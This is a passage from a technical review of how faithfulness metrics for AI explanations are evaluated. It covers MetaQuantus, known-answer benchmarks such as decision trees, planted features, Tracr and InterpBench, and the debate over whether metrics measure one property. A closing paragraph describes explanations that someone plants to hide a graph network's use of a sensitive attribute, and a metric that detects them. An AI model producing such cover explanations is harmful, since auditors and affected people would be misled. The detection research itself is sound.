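| Fresh random numbers, three methods (reasoned) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.458 |

The confidence metric would match the best score that any real metric got in a single test. It might do slightly worse in practice, because noise can lower a very confident network's confidence more often than it raises it, and heavy noise might not change the prediction on every image. Looking at the four parts of the score separately wouldn't distinguish it from real faithfulness metrics either, because its only mediocre part is the p-value, where they also get 0.5.

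The confidence metric passes because MetaQuantus disrupts the image or the network, and never the explanation alone. The metric's formula includes the network's output, so its score can react to disruption regardless of the explanation. Hedström and colleagues chose this design because they can verify that a change to the image or the weights is disruptive by checking the predicted class, and there is no such check for a change to an explanation. But the design doesn't isolate the explanation's effect on the score, which is what a faithfulness metric is supposed to capture. The confidence metric would fail on Chan and colleagues' golden set, because a real and a random explanation of the same text would always get the same score, making its diagnosticity 0.

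Pixel-flipping may have benefited from the same effect. Its curve starts at the network's output for the original class, so scrambling the weights can lower the whole curve regardless of the heatmap. Because a smaller area is better, the lower curve should count against the metric in the disruption test, unless the test treats a larger area as better. Hedström and colleagues reverse the comparison for metrics on which lower is better, but they name only the robustness metrics as an example. If they didn't reverse it for pixel-flipping, its 0.863 in the weights test may mostly reflect the network's loss of confidence.

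### A correct metric can fail the disruption test

The disruption test assumes that explanations become less faithful when the network is badly disrupted, but this isn't always true. In the purely additive version of the toy review, the phrases a, b and c add 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3 to the score. Leave-one-out attribution recovers these weights exactly, so its infidelity is 0, the best possible value. If the weights are scrambled to 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1, the model becomes useless for judging reviews, but leave-one-out recovers the new weights exactly too, and its infidelity is still 0. This is correct, because the explanation describes the scrambled model as accurately as it described the original. MetaQuantus would nevertheless give the infidelity metric 0 on both disruption parts and 0.5 overall, the same as a metric whose scores never change.

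Hedström and colleagues partly anticipate this. They argue that an ideal metric's scores start close to their upper limit, so a disruption that changes them can only lower them. They add that this may not always hold, and that in practice they don't expect an inter-consistency near 1 after disruption. Their own results for max-sensitivity, which measures how stable explanations are, include an example. After they scrambled the ImageNet network's weights, the metric's scores clearly shifted, with an intra-consistency of 1.000, but got worse in only 2.3 per cent of cases.

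Hedström and colleagues state that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid and warn against rushing to conclusions from the scores. The two examples suggest a stronger caution about the average, since an irrelevant metric can get 0.875 and a correct one can get 0.5. I would put most weight on inter-consistency after minor changes. If noise of a thousandth of the pixel range changes the ranking of explanation methods on most images, the metric is unsuitable for choosing a method from a single image, whatever it measures.

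### Tuning a metric and comparing categories

Hedström and colleagues also suggest using the scores to choose a metric's settings. They tried faithfulness correlation on ImageNet with three ways of filling in removed features (black, the mean, and random values) and four subset sizes (28, 52, 102 and 128 features). They picked the mean with 102 features because it had the highest meta-consistency, though all 12 combinations scored much alike. They contrast this similarity with earlier studies, which found that such settings changed evaluation results a great deal.

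The two findings are compatible. Meta-consistency compares a setting only with itself, so if the black fill-in always ranked gradients first and the mean always ranked them last, both could get the same score. Scores are also unlikely to differ much between settings if the metric performs like a random number generator under most of them. This kind of tuning can therefore find a steadier setting, but it doesn't show which ranking to believe. Cherry-picking remains a concern because someone has to choose the settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), a study of how people can manipulate evaluations, points out that faithfulness metrics have at least three.

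The other use is to check whether metrics in one category measure the same thing. Two earlier studies, by Tomsett et al. and Gevaert et al., correlated the metrics' scores and found little agreement between different kinds of faithfulness metric. Hedström et al. instead correlated the metrics' results on the four-part test. These results correlated more strongly within a category than between categories on all the datasets, but the correlations varied so much that more research is needed.

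I doubt that a high rank correlation between two metrics' parts is evidence of a shared property. In the weights test on cMNIST, the four parts were 0.490, 0.934, 0.188 and 0.634 for faithfulness correlation, and 0.495, 0.995, 0.295 and 0.701 for pixel-flipping. The parts fall in the same order for both metrics, so their rank correlation is 1. But on the same dataset, one metric ranked the gradient method first and the other ranked it last. Two metrics can therefore have the same strengths and weaknesses in these tests and still disagree about which explanation is best.

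### Later frameworks

The clearest later use of MetaQuantus comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, start from the problem that a raw score doesn't tell a user whether an explanation is good by the standards of that image. Their Quality Gap Estimate subtracts the score of the reversed explanation, in which the most important feature gets the lowest importance value, the second most important gets the second lowest, and so on:

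$$\text{QGE}(e) = q(e) - q(e^{\text{inv}})$$

If a heatmap scores 0.7 and its reverse scores 0.2, the gap is 0.5. If both score 0.7, the gap is 0 because reversing the order of the pixels doesn't change the score.

They compared subtracting the reversed explanation's score with the usual practice of subtracting a random explanation's score. On one of two image datasets, subtracting the reversed explanation's score raised pixel-flipping's meta-consistency from 0.579 to 0.801, mainly because the scores got worse more consistently after disruption. Two localisation metrics showed no significant gain. The subtraction also partly fixes the confidence counterexample. The confidence metric gives an explanation and its reverse the same score, so the difference is always 0, and the metric's meta-consistency would drop from 0.875 to 0.5.

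The repaired metric doesn't always agree with the original. Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored all 3,628,800 possible orderings of the features in a small ten-column dataset. The gap ranked about 85 per cent of pairs of orderings the same way as pixel-flipping did. MetaQuantus can show that the new scores are steadier, but not which version is right about the other 15 per cent.

Rival frameworks have returned to testing metrics on explanations whose order from better to worse is known. Zheng and colleagues use increasingly noisy heatmaps, and Zaman and Srivastava use pairs of explanations made by editing the model. The confidence metric would fail the heatmap test because it would give every heatmap the same score. Both frameworks test the link between an explanation's quality and its score, which MetaQuantus leaves out, but their results depend on the assumed order being correct.

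Few programmers seem to have built on the MetaQuantus code. Its undated *MetaQuantus* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 38 users who bookmarked it and one who copied it to make changes. According to PyPI's *MetaQuantus* page, the tests run on any model written in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks, but the experiments cover only the four image datasets, and the results vary slightly with the random seed.

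*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) takes up the idea that every metric should come with test results. It proposes a standard form for publishing a metric, with entries for its assumptions, its sensitivity and stability analysis, and its correlation with related metrics. If metrics disagree, their designers should state which property they prioritize for the intended use, and why. The form would make weak evidence easier to spot, but people would still have to decide which tests to accept.

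In 2023, Hedström and colleagues wrote that they were not interested in developing another metric, because the field needed ways to judge the ones it had. But *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) called the existing approaches "pre-paradigmatic" and "difficult to calibrate", and proposed a new faithfulness metric. It is meant to combine the existing perturbation tests in one measure with no threshold to set, and to account for the non-linear way networks map inputs to outputs.

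## The view that metrics must be checked on models whose workings are known

The golden set assumes that a real explanation is better than a random one, and MetaQuantus does not evaluate the explanations. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) object that reliability checks like those of Tomsett's and Hedström's teams assume certain conditions without proving them, and that the two teams chose different conditions. They prefer to test metrics on a model whose workings are known, so that wrong scores can be clearly identified.

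Researchers have found several ways to get a model whose workings are known, and many use one to grade explanation methods. Validating a metric also requires checking whether the metric's ranking matches the correct one.

### Transparent models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its weights are visible, but the correct explanation still depends on the reference value the input is compared with. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1, averages 2 across the dataset, and is 2 for the current input. It contributes 2 compared with a value of zero, and nothing compared with the average. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, use a similar feature to show why explanation methods with different reference values disagree. The choice of reference value affects metrics too. A metric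 that replaces the feature with zero measures a drop of 2 in the output and gives a worse score to an explanation that assigns the feature 0, although 0 is correct relative to the average.

Miró-Nicolau and his co-authors used decision trees, which reach a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no questions, each about one pixel. They trained one tree on 50,000 images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar shapes over photographs of textures. The trees predict a number calculated from how many of each shape the image contains. The explanation of a prediction marks the pixels tested on the image's path through the tree, weighted by impurity, which is how mixed the training examples were at each question.

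They regard this explanation as perfect, so every metric should return its best possible value. None did, on average, over the 2,000 test images.

| Metric | Expected value | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AOPC, deleting regions | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

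Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics aren't reliable enough for real use. The AOPC result doesn't support this, because 1 is the wrong target. The trees learned to predict values between −0.917 and 0.917, so if a tree predicts 0 for an image, its output can't fall by 1, whatever the explanation. Edin and colleagues object to comparing raw AOPC scores between models for the same reason.

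The "perfect" explanation is also open to doubt. Take a tree that outputs 0.4 if pixel A is bright and pixel B is dark, and 0.9 otherwise. It checks A first, and checks B only if A is bright. When both are bright, the output is 0.9, and darkening B lowers it to 0.4 but darkening A doesn't change it. If all four combinations are equally common and impurity is the variance of the output, A gets a weight of 0.047 and B gets 0.0625. The explanation therefore gives A three quarters of B's importance even though darkening A has no effect on this image, so it is reasonable for a metric to score the explanation lower.

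The two correlations fell sharply when the backgrounds changed, which is harder to excuse. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar inputs that deletion creates on textured images. The second tree's impurity weights may also have matched its behaviour less well. The experiment also scores only one explanation per image, so it can't show whether a metric would rank that explanation above worse ones. Adding more and more noise to the path weights, as Zheng and colleagues did with heatmaps, would test this.

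### Data with planted features

Another approach is to control the data. The tester generates inputs whose label depends on a chosen feature, trains an ordinary network on them, and treats the location of that feature as the correct explanation.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked a removal metric using series of 150 random readings. Each series contained one planted pattern, such as a wave or a shift in level, at a random position, and the two classes differed only in the pattern's strength or length. The researchers trained two kinds of network, ResNet and InceptionTime, on eight such datasets and scored three explanation methods in two ways. The first score measures overlap with the planted pattern, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The second is the removal metric, called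 the degradation score. It is the network's confidence after deleting the readings the explanation ranks least relevant, minus its confidence after deleting those ranked most relevant, so higher is better.

The two scores usually ranked the classes differently by explanation quality. Overlap was higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern on seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for the other class on six. Spearman correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

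Baer and colleagues' detailed results also show whether the metric ranked the explanation methods correctly. The table covers the dataset whose classes differ in the strength of a wave, with random noise as the fill-in. Filling in zeros gives the same rankings.

| Network and class | Order by overlap with the planted wave | Order by degradation score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, weak wave | Occlusion 0.31, gradient 0.22, Integrated Gradients 0.17 | Integrated Gradients 0.55, occlusion 0.33, gradient 0.27 |
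| ResNet, strong wave | Occlusion 0.68, gradient 0.36, Integrated Gradients 0.26 | Occlusion 0.23, gradient 0.08, Integrated Gradients −0.07 |
| InceptionTime, weak wave | Integrated Gradients 0.26, occlusion 0.22, gradient 0.14 | Integrated Gradients 0.38, occlusion 0.26, gradient 0.23 |
| InceptionTime, strong wave | Occlusion 0.68, Integrated Gradients 0.65, gradient 0.57 | Gradient 0.46, occlusion 0.43, Integrated Gradients 0.41 |

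The metric ranked all the methods correctly in two of the four cases. In the other two, it gave the top rank to the method with the least overlap. It was right about the strong wave on one network and the weak wave on the other, so a tester who checked only one network would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Graph networks, which classify structures such as molecules, have a similar problem. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, examined the standard metrics for explanations of these networks, which are essentially comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In a common dataset of molecules, a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms is supposed to determine whether the molecule causes mutations. The correct explanation has only two connections, so the sufficiency test runs the network on a fragment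 far smaller than any molecule it was trained on. Zheng and colleagues report that metrics less sensitive to such unfamiliar inputs agree better with the known explanations.

### Whether the network uses the planted feature

One objection to planting a feature in the data is that the network may not use it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the true label from those that influence the model's prediction. Faithfulness concerns only the model, so if a network has learned a spurious pattern, a faithful explanation should show that pattern, even though it scores badly against the planted feature.

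*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, goes further and accepts a known answer only for models built by hand, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also notes the criticism that a fixed answer does not change with the model being explained. If someone scrambled the weights of one of Baer and colleagues' networks, for example, the planted wave would still count as the "correct" explanation of its output.

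Baer and colleagues' own results suggest that this happens in practice. When the planted pattern was a shift in level that lasted longer for one class, InceptionTime classified every test series correctly, but occlusion's overlap with the longer shifts was −0.18, worse than marking readings at random. Baer and colleagues suggest that the explanations mark the moments where the level changes, and accept that a network may legitimately use only those moments in the window. If it does, the overlap score wrongly marks down the explanation, and the degradation score shouldn't be faulted for disagreeing with it.

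Defenders can answer that a very accurate network must have learned the planted feature. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues prove something close to this. In a two-class task where a small part of each graph is enough to determine the label, any network with nearly the lowest possible error rate also has a small explanation. But they define an explanation by the information it carries, and two features that always occur together carry the same information, even though the network may respond to only one of them. The proof also assumes that if one graph's explanation appears inside another graph, it is that graph's explanation too. This excludes redundancy, because no graph can then contain two different explanations.

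A more direct reply is to intervene on the feature. Suppose the tester adds a small yellow square to every training photograph of one class. To check whether the network uses the square, the tester adds it to photographs of other classes and sees whether the answers switch. If they do, the square matters, but other features may matter too. The pasted-patch metric in Gevaert and colleagues' study works on a similar principle.

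### Photographs with known relevant regions

Some image benchmarks use real photographs. One that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues review pastes objects from one collection onto scenes from another and labels each image with both its object and its scene. A network trained to name the object should rely on the pasted region, and one trained to name the scene should rely on the rest. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticize the benchmark because its scores compare models with each other and don't measure how good any one explanation is.

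Fresz and colleagues score explanations on mosaics of photographs, assuming that a network's evidence for "cat" lies in the cat photographs. This assumption may fail for the B-cos networks they tested, which are designed to provide their own explanations. These explanations tend to highlight the upper left corner of the image. Fresz and colleagues suspect that the network uses the image's edges to replace a constant term that its designers had removed. If so, an explanation that highlights the corner is faithful, but it scores lower whenever the photograph there belongs to another class. A low score can therefore come from a poor explanation of a good network or a good explanation of a poor one.

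Rao and colleagues' version, which Fresz and colleagues describe, removes most of this ambiguity. It gives each photograph in the mosaic its own output head, so no information passes between photographs and an explanation that highlights the wrong one is certainly wrong. This comes close to building the correct explanation into the network, but it doesn't determine which pixels matter within the right photograph.

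Hesse and colleagues created FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose parts, such as the beak and wings, determine their class. To measure how important a part is to the network, the tester redraws the bird without it and records how far the network's output falls. Redrawing the whole image avoids leaving a hole that would have to be filled. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extended the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested.

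This is a good way to test a metric's fill-in. If greying out the wings lowers the output about as much as redrawing the bird without them, the grey patch itself has little effect. But this test can't independently check the rest of a removal metric, because the "known answer" also comes from a removal test. On the toy review, the known answer would be the leave-one-out attribution, so any metric that deletes one phrase at a time would agree with it.

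### Networks built from a program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues released Tracr in 2023 to supply models whose internal workings are known exactly. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), which then carries out the program step by step.

One such program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For "x a x x" it outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The compiled network needs two components. One marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and the other averages the marks up to the current position. Together they form the correct circuit, so a good faithfulness score should penalise any proposed circuit that leaves one out.

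Whether a removal test detects an essential component can depend on the fill-in value. Suppose the tester replaces the marking component's output with its average over many texts, and half of all tokens are x. The averaging component then outputs 1/2 everywhere. The correct answer at the second position is also 1/2, so the removal changes nothing there and the essential marking component looks useless. Filling in zeros instead changes that answer from 1/2 to 0. In an ordinary network, nobody could tell which fill-in value gave the misleading result, but here the tester can, because the program is known.

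Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and components outside the circuit do nothing, so almost any test can switch them off without changing the output. InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues published in 2024, contains more realistic networks, trained to follow a program so that their circuits are known. Training swaps one component's output between two inputs, and the network learns to give the answer the program would give if the corresponding step had been swapped. The network also learns to keep its answer unchanged when components outside the circuit are swapped.

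Gupta and colleagues used these networks to compare methods for finding circuits, not to test the scores themselves. Checking a score would require making circuits of known quality, for example by removing parts of the correct circuit or adding irrelevant ones, and testing whether the score ranks them correctly. Training also protects these networks only against swapping activations between inputs, so a score that replaces activations with zeros may still damage them. In ordinary language models, even less is known about the correct circuit to check scores against.

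### Sharing credit among redundant features

Full knowledge of the model doesn't settle every ranking. We know how the toy review model works, but it is still unclear whether phrases a and b should get 0 or 0.25 each. *Zorro* (2021), a study of explanations for graph networks, makes the same point about real networks, where several different explanations of one output can all score high on comprehensiveness-type metrics. The complete input also gets the highest possible score, although it explains nothing.

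Even without redundancy, the correct ranking of explanation methods can depend on their purpose. Koenen and Wright generated data from additive formulas, trained networks on it, and compared explanation methods with the true effects. Plain gradients correlated poorly with each feature's actual contribution, and for some categorical features the correlation was negative. But they were nearly perfect at picking out the ten features that mattered among twenty when the effects were linear or categorical. Methods that use a single average input as their reference did well on the correlations and noticeably worse at picking features. Whether a metric should rank gradients last therefore depends on which of these tests is the standard.

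One reply is to test metrics only on comparisons that every reasonable rule decides the same way. If the toy review had a fourth phrase, d, that the model ignored, an explanation that gave all the credit to d would be worse than one that gave it all to c, under any rule for dividing credit between a and b. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, which studies how well people understand explanations, used a similar idea to make heatmaps that overlap a known region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. A metric should rank them in that order, provided the network uses the whole region. These tests can expose a bad metric, but they leave out contested comparisons, such as leave-one-out against Shapley.

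Other researchers use explanations that are good or bad by construction, without needing to understand the model. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tests metrics for explanations that describe a model in terms of concepts. It uses the model itself as the perfect explanation and compares it with two randomised ones. The study's own metric, SURF, gave clearly worse scores to the randomised versions. At the other extreme, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately absurd heatmap called Fake-CAM that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. (For explanations written by language models, Zaman and Srivastava get their known order by editing the model.)

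### Whether results on small models transfer

The objection that worries practitioners most is that a metric may work on a toy model but fail on the network they care about. Tomsett and colleagues stopped using their generated images for this reason.

Supporters can reply that failure is still informative, because there is no reason to trust a metric on an unknown case if it gets a known one wrong. This is persuasive when the failure comes from the metric's logic, as when the complete input gets a top score. It is weaker when the failure may come from the toy model, since a decision tree's output can jump when a single pixel crosses a threshold, while a large image classifier's output usually changes more gradually.

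Results also vary between small models. Faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30 between two sets of simple shapes. The degradation score ranked methods correctly for one class on one network, and for the opposite class on another network trained on the same waves. If results don't carry over between small models, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to a model with billions of weights.

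Researchers could get better evidence by ranking a dozen metrics by how often each one puts explanations in the correct order, first on compiled networks, then on InterpBench networks, and then on larger pretrained networks fine-tuned to rely on a planted shortcut, with an intervention to confirm that they rely on it. The planted features would have to include redundant ones, since large networks probably have many. If the ranking stayed much the same at each step, it would be reasonable to expect it to hold for an ordinary network of similar size. If it changed between steps, a good result on a small model would be weak evidence that a metric works on a large one.

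## The view that different metrics answer different questions

Knowing exactly how the toy review model works did not settle whether phrases a and b should each get 0 or 0.25. Shanklin and colleagues think the word "faithful" leaves such questions open. On their view, two metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders and both be correct, because they test different statements about the model. If so, better tests and fully known models would not make the metrics agree, and people would have to decide which statement an explanation needs to get right.

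The opposing view is that faithfulness is a single property that nobody can observe directly, and that every metric measures it with varying amounts of error.

### A common form for eight metrics

Shanklin and colleagues write each metric as a combination of three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the model receives. The assessment rule turns the model's scores on the original and altered inputs into a number. The aggregation rule combines the numbers from all the comparisons. With ω for a comparison, ν for the distribution it comes from, ℓ for the assessment rule and 𝒜 for the aggregation rule, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

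$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

They call one choice of all three parts a specification.

In the toy review, comprehensiveness tests the rationale {a} with one comparison, the text without a, and its assessment is the fall in the score. Sufficiency also uses one comparison, the text with only a, and its assessment is minus the fall, so that higher is better. AOPC uses the same assessment as comprehensiveness but averages it over a series of growing deletions. Infidelity's assessment is minus the squared gap between the predicted and actual falls. Faithfulness correlation records both falls for each comparison and aggregates them with a correlation instead of an average.

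A translation into this form counts only if it ranks every pair of explanations as the original metric does. Shanklin and colleagues give such translations for eight metrics and sort them into three families.

| Family | What counts in an explanation's favour | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The importance scores predict or track changes in the model's score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
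| Dependence | The model's score moves when the tester disturbs the important features | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support | The model's score stays high when the tester keeps the important features, or hardly moves when the tester disturbs the others | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

PGI and PGU, the "prediction gaps" on important and unimportant features, add random noise to those features and measure how far the prediction moves in either direction. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in order of importance.

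Metrics within a family can still disagree. Suppose deleting a word raises the model's confidence by 0.2 because the word counted against the prediction. Comprehensiveness gives the word −0.2, while a metric that, like PGI, ignores the direction of the change gives it +0.2.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They may share one idea but fill in its details differently for different uses. Or they may agree on the exact quantity but estimate it with different errors, as when two teams approximate the same set of altered inputs in different ways. The sources can occur together, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that differences in the details explain most of the disagreement among the eight metrics.

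People who hold this view argue mainly that an explanation can be read as more than one claim. A reader can take the rationale {a} to mean that the toy model's score depends on a, which is false because the score stays at 0.9 without a. A reader can also take it to mean that a is enough to produce most of the score, which is true because a alone gives 0.6. Whether the rationale is accurate therefore depends on which reading someone chooses.

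They also argue from the translations, in which all eight metrics assess an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. The metrics therefore seem to share one idea of accuracy and differ only in the details. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the common form allows only metrics that use no other information about the model, so any metric that fits the form shares that idea by construction.

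Researchers outside this group do hold rival ideas. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness by the model's reasoning process, not its behaviour. They found no consistent formal definition in the literature, but they traced the existing tests to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is therefore unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
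- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently. This assumption underlies the tests that delete features.

Only the deletion tests fit Shanklin and colleagues' form, because the other two kinds compare several explanations with each other. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the independence assumption, and the toy review violates it because a and b are redundant.

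Two programs can also behave identically but reason differently. One program for the toy review might look for a first and check for b only if a is missing, while another looks for both and counts them once. Both give the same score for all eight combinations of phrases, so no deletion metric can distinguish them. But when all three phrases are present, the first program never checks for b. An explanation that gives b no credit therefore describes the first program's reasoning accurately, but the second's less accurately.

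The *User guidelines* for Quantus, the software that Hedström and colleagues used, mention another ambiguity, whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data. If a model uses only one of two highly correlated features, an explanation that names only that feature is true to the model, though the data would support naming either. ROAR, which retrains the network after deleting pixels, tests explanations more against the data than against the model. Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their common form because retraining changes the model.

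Srinivas complains in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that thousands of papers on feature attribution and related methods have still not led to a single agreed definition or a gold-standard evaluation.

### What a credit-denial notice settles

If the general idea of faithfulness is incomplete, the setting in which people use an explanation might supply the missing details. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official interpretation requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rules therefore require a faithful notice, but they don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

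Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons given in a credit denial notice. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the model's score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this method ranks possible notices of a fixed length in the same order as a variant of faithfulness correlation.

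The choice of reference profile can change the main reason for a risk score, even in an additive model. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to an applicant's risk score for each percentage point of the credit limit in use, and 0.15 for each year that the credit history falls short of the reference. The applicant uses 90 per cent of the limit and has a four-year history. Compared with a borderline approved applicant (50 per cent, six years), credit use adds 0.8 and the short history adds 0.3, so credit use is the main reason. Compared with an excellent applicant (10 per cent, 20 years), credit use adds 1.6 and the short history adds 2.4, so the short history is the main reason.

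Shanklin and colleagues think the lending setting narrows the choice of reference. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short, so the reference should lie near the cut-off for approval. The bank's method allows this, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation supports this by comparing applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The other compares them with all applicants, so the regulation doesn't require a borderline reference.

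The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and high credit use together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But if the credit-use figure was a mistake, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

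Extending the example shows that three reasonable rules choose three different notices.

| Reasons named | Average Shapley share | Average fall when one factor is corrected alone | Fall when both are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | **2.75** | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Short history, credit use | 2 | **4** | 4 |
| Credit use, late payments | 2.5 | 3.5 | **7** |

(Replacing credit use with short history in the last row gives the same numbers.)

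The goal of helping applicants is a reason not to use the Shapley rule here, but it doesn't establish either alternative. If a penalty applied when either of two factors was bad, and both were bad, correcting one alone would change nothing, so a rule based on single corrections would credit neither. Phrases a and b in the toy review raise the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley shares has to justify them for this purpose. They did not examine whether the setting supports the assessment and aggregation rules.

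Which errors matter most also depends on how the explanation will be used. Subhash and colleagues point out that a loan applicant needs a list of features without false positives, because acting on a listed feature ought to change the outcome. A scientist who studies a model of protein interactions may prefer a list with some false positives to one that omits a real effect, since an expert can discard the false ones. Neither use fully determines a metric, but each gives a reason to weight some errors more heavily.

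### Evidence from graph networks and image classifiers

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, reached a similar position by studying graph networks, where an explanation is a part of the input graph. They also rewrote the existing metrics in one form, in which "sufficiency" is the average change in the output when the tester alters the rest of the graph, and "necessity" is the average change when the tester alters the explanation. The metrics differ in how they measure the change and in which alterations they allow.

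Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, choosing different alterations can shift a faithfulness score by as much as the measure of change allows. They conclude that nobody can interpret a score without knowing these settings, and that a bank certifying its own explanations should not be able to withhold those settings.

Their experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. They compared three networks that produce their own explanations, on artificial graphs. One test replaced the explanation's surroundings with those from another graph and also deleted random connections. LECI beat GSAT on that test by 81 to 78 on sufficiency, normalised so that higher is better. When the test only deleted connections, GSAT won by 84 to 82. The spreads over five training runs were one to three points, so chance could explain the reversal. The ranking also compares explanations of different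 networks, so it has the problem Edin and colleagues found with raw AOPC.

Decker and Tresp (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, use an index to measure how much two criteria systematically conflict for a single input. They also use a generalized eigen-analysis to find the parts of an attribution where the conflict is concentrated. The criteria include faithfulness, robustness and sparsity, as well as alternative versions of the same metric. They report that on image classifiers this analysis reveals things that evaluating each metric separately does not.

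In the toy review, we can locate the conflict between infidelity with single deletions and infidelity with a and b deleted together. The two tests conflict only over the scores of a and b. A score of 0.3 for c satisfies both, so a user who only cares about c can ignore the disagreement.

### The case for a common target

Shanklin and colleagues reject the idea that the metrics are different indicators of one thing. They argue that the metrics must define different quantities because each translation reproduces its metric exactly. But exact formulas for a mercury thermometer and a resistance thermometer would also define different quantities, even though both instruments measure temperature. The first measures the length of a column of liquid, and the second measures how strongly a wire resists an electric current.

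One reply is that good thermometers rank objects by warmth in the same order, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency often rank explanations differently. But systematic disagreement may also come from a bad instrument. Water is densest at about 4 °C, so a thermometer filled with water would rank a bath at 1 °C as warmer than one at 4 °C. Physicists can conclude that this thermometer is wrong, rather than that it measures another kind of temperature, because a well-tested theory and many other thermometers contradict it. Faithfulness has no such theory, so when comprehensiveness gives phrase a no credit, it is hard to say whether the metric has failed.

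The argument about the two readings of {a} holds up better against the thermometer comparison. Two thermometers that disagree about one bath can't both be right, but both readings of {a} can be, because a supports most of the model's score by itself even though the score doesn't depend on a. A defender of a single construct can answer that a fully faithful explanation has to be accurate on both readings. Azzolin and colleagues define faithfulness this way, as the harmonic mean of normalised sufficiency and necessity. A sufficiency of 0.9 and a necessity of 0.1 give a mean of only 0.18, so passing one test doesn't make up for failing the other. But this definition stipulates how to combine the two properties without showing that one underlying property produces both scores.

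Some metrics are also poor measures of what they are meant to measure. Azzolin and colleagues prove that three common measures of necessity don't change when someone pads an explanation with irrelevant connections. One of them, RFid+, deletes each connection in the explanation with a fixed probability, such as 0.3. If only one connection matters, the test deletes it 30 per cent of the time, whether the explanation contains two connections or ten. If the test instead deleted exactly one connection at random, the chance of deleting the one that matters would fall from 1/2 with two connections to 1/10 with ten, and the padded explanation would get a worse score.

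Azzolin and colleagues tested how RFid+ responds to padding by enlarging GSAT's explanations from the top 30 per cent of connections to the top 90 per cent. RFid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while their version with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34. They want an explanation to contain all and only the relevant elements, so RFid+'s insensitivity to padding is a defect for that purpose.

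The later paper *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations unrelated to how a graph neural network infers its labels. These can arise naturally, or someone can plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. The paper introduces a metric that reliably marks them as unfaithful. Such explanations are unfaithful under any sensible definition, so a metric that rates them as faithful is wrong.

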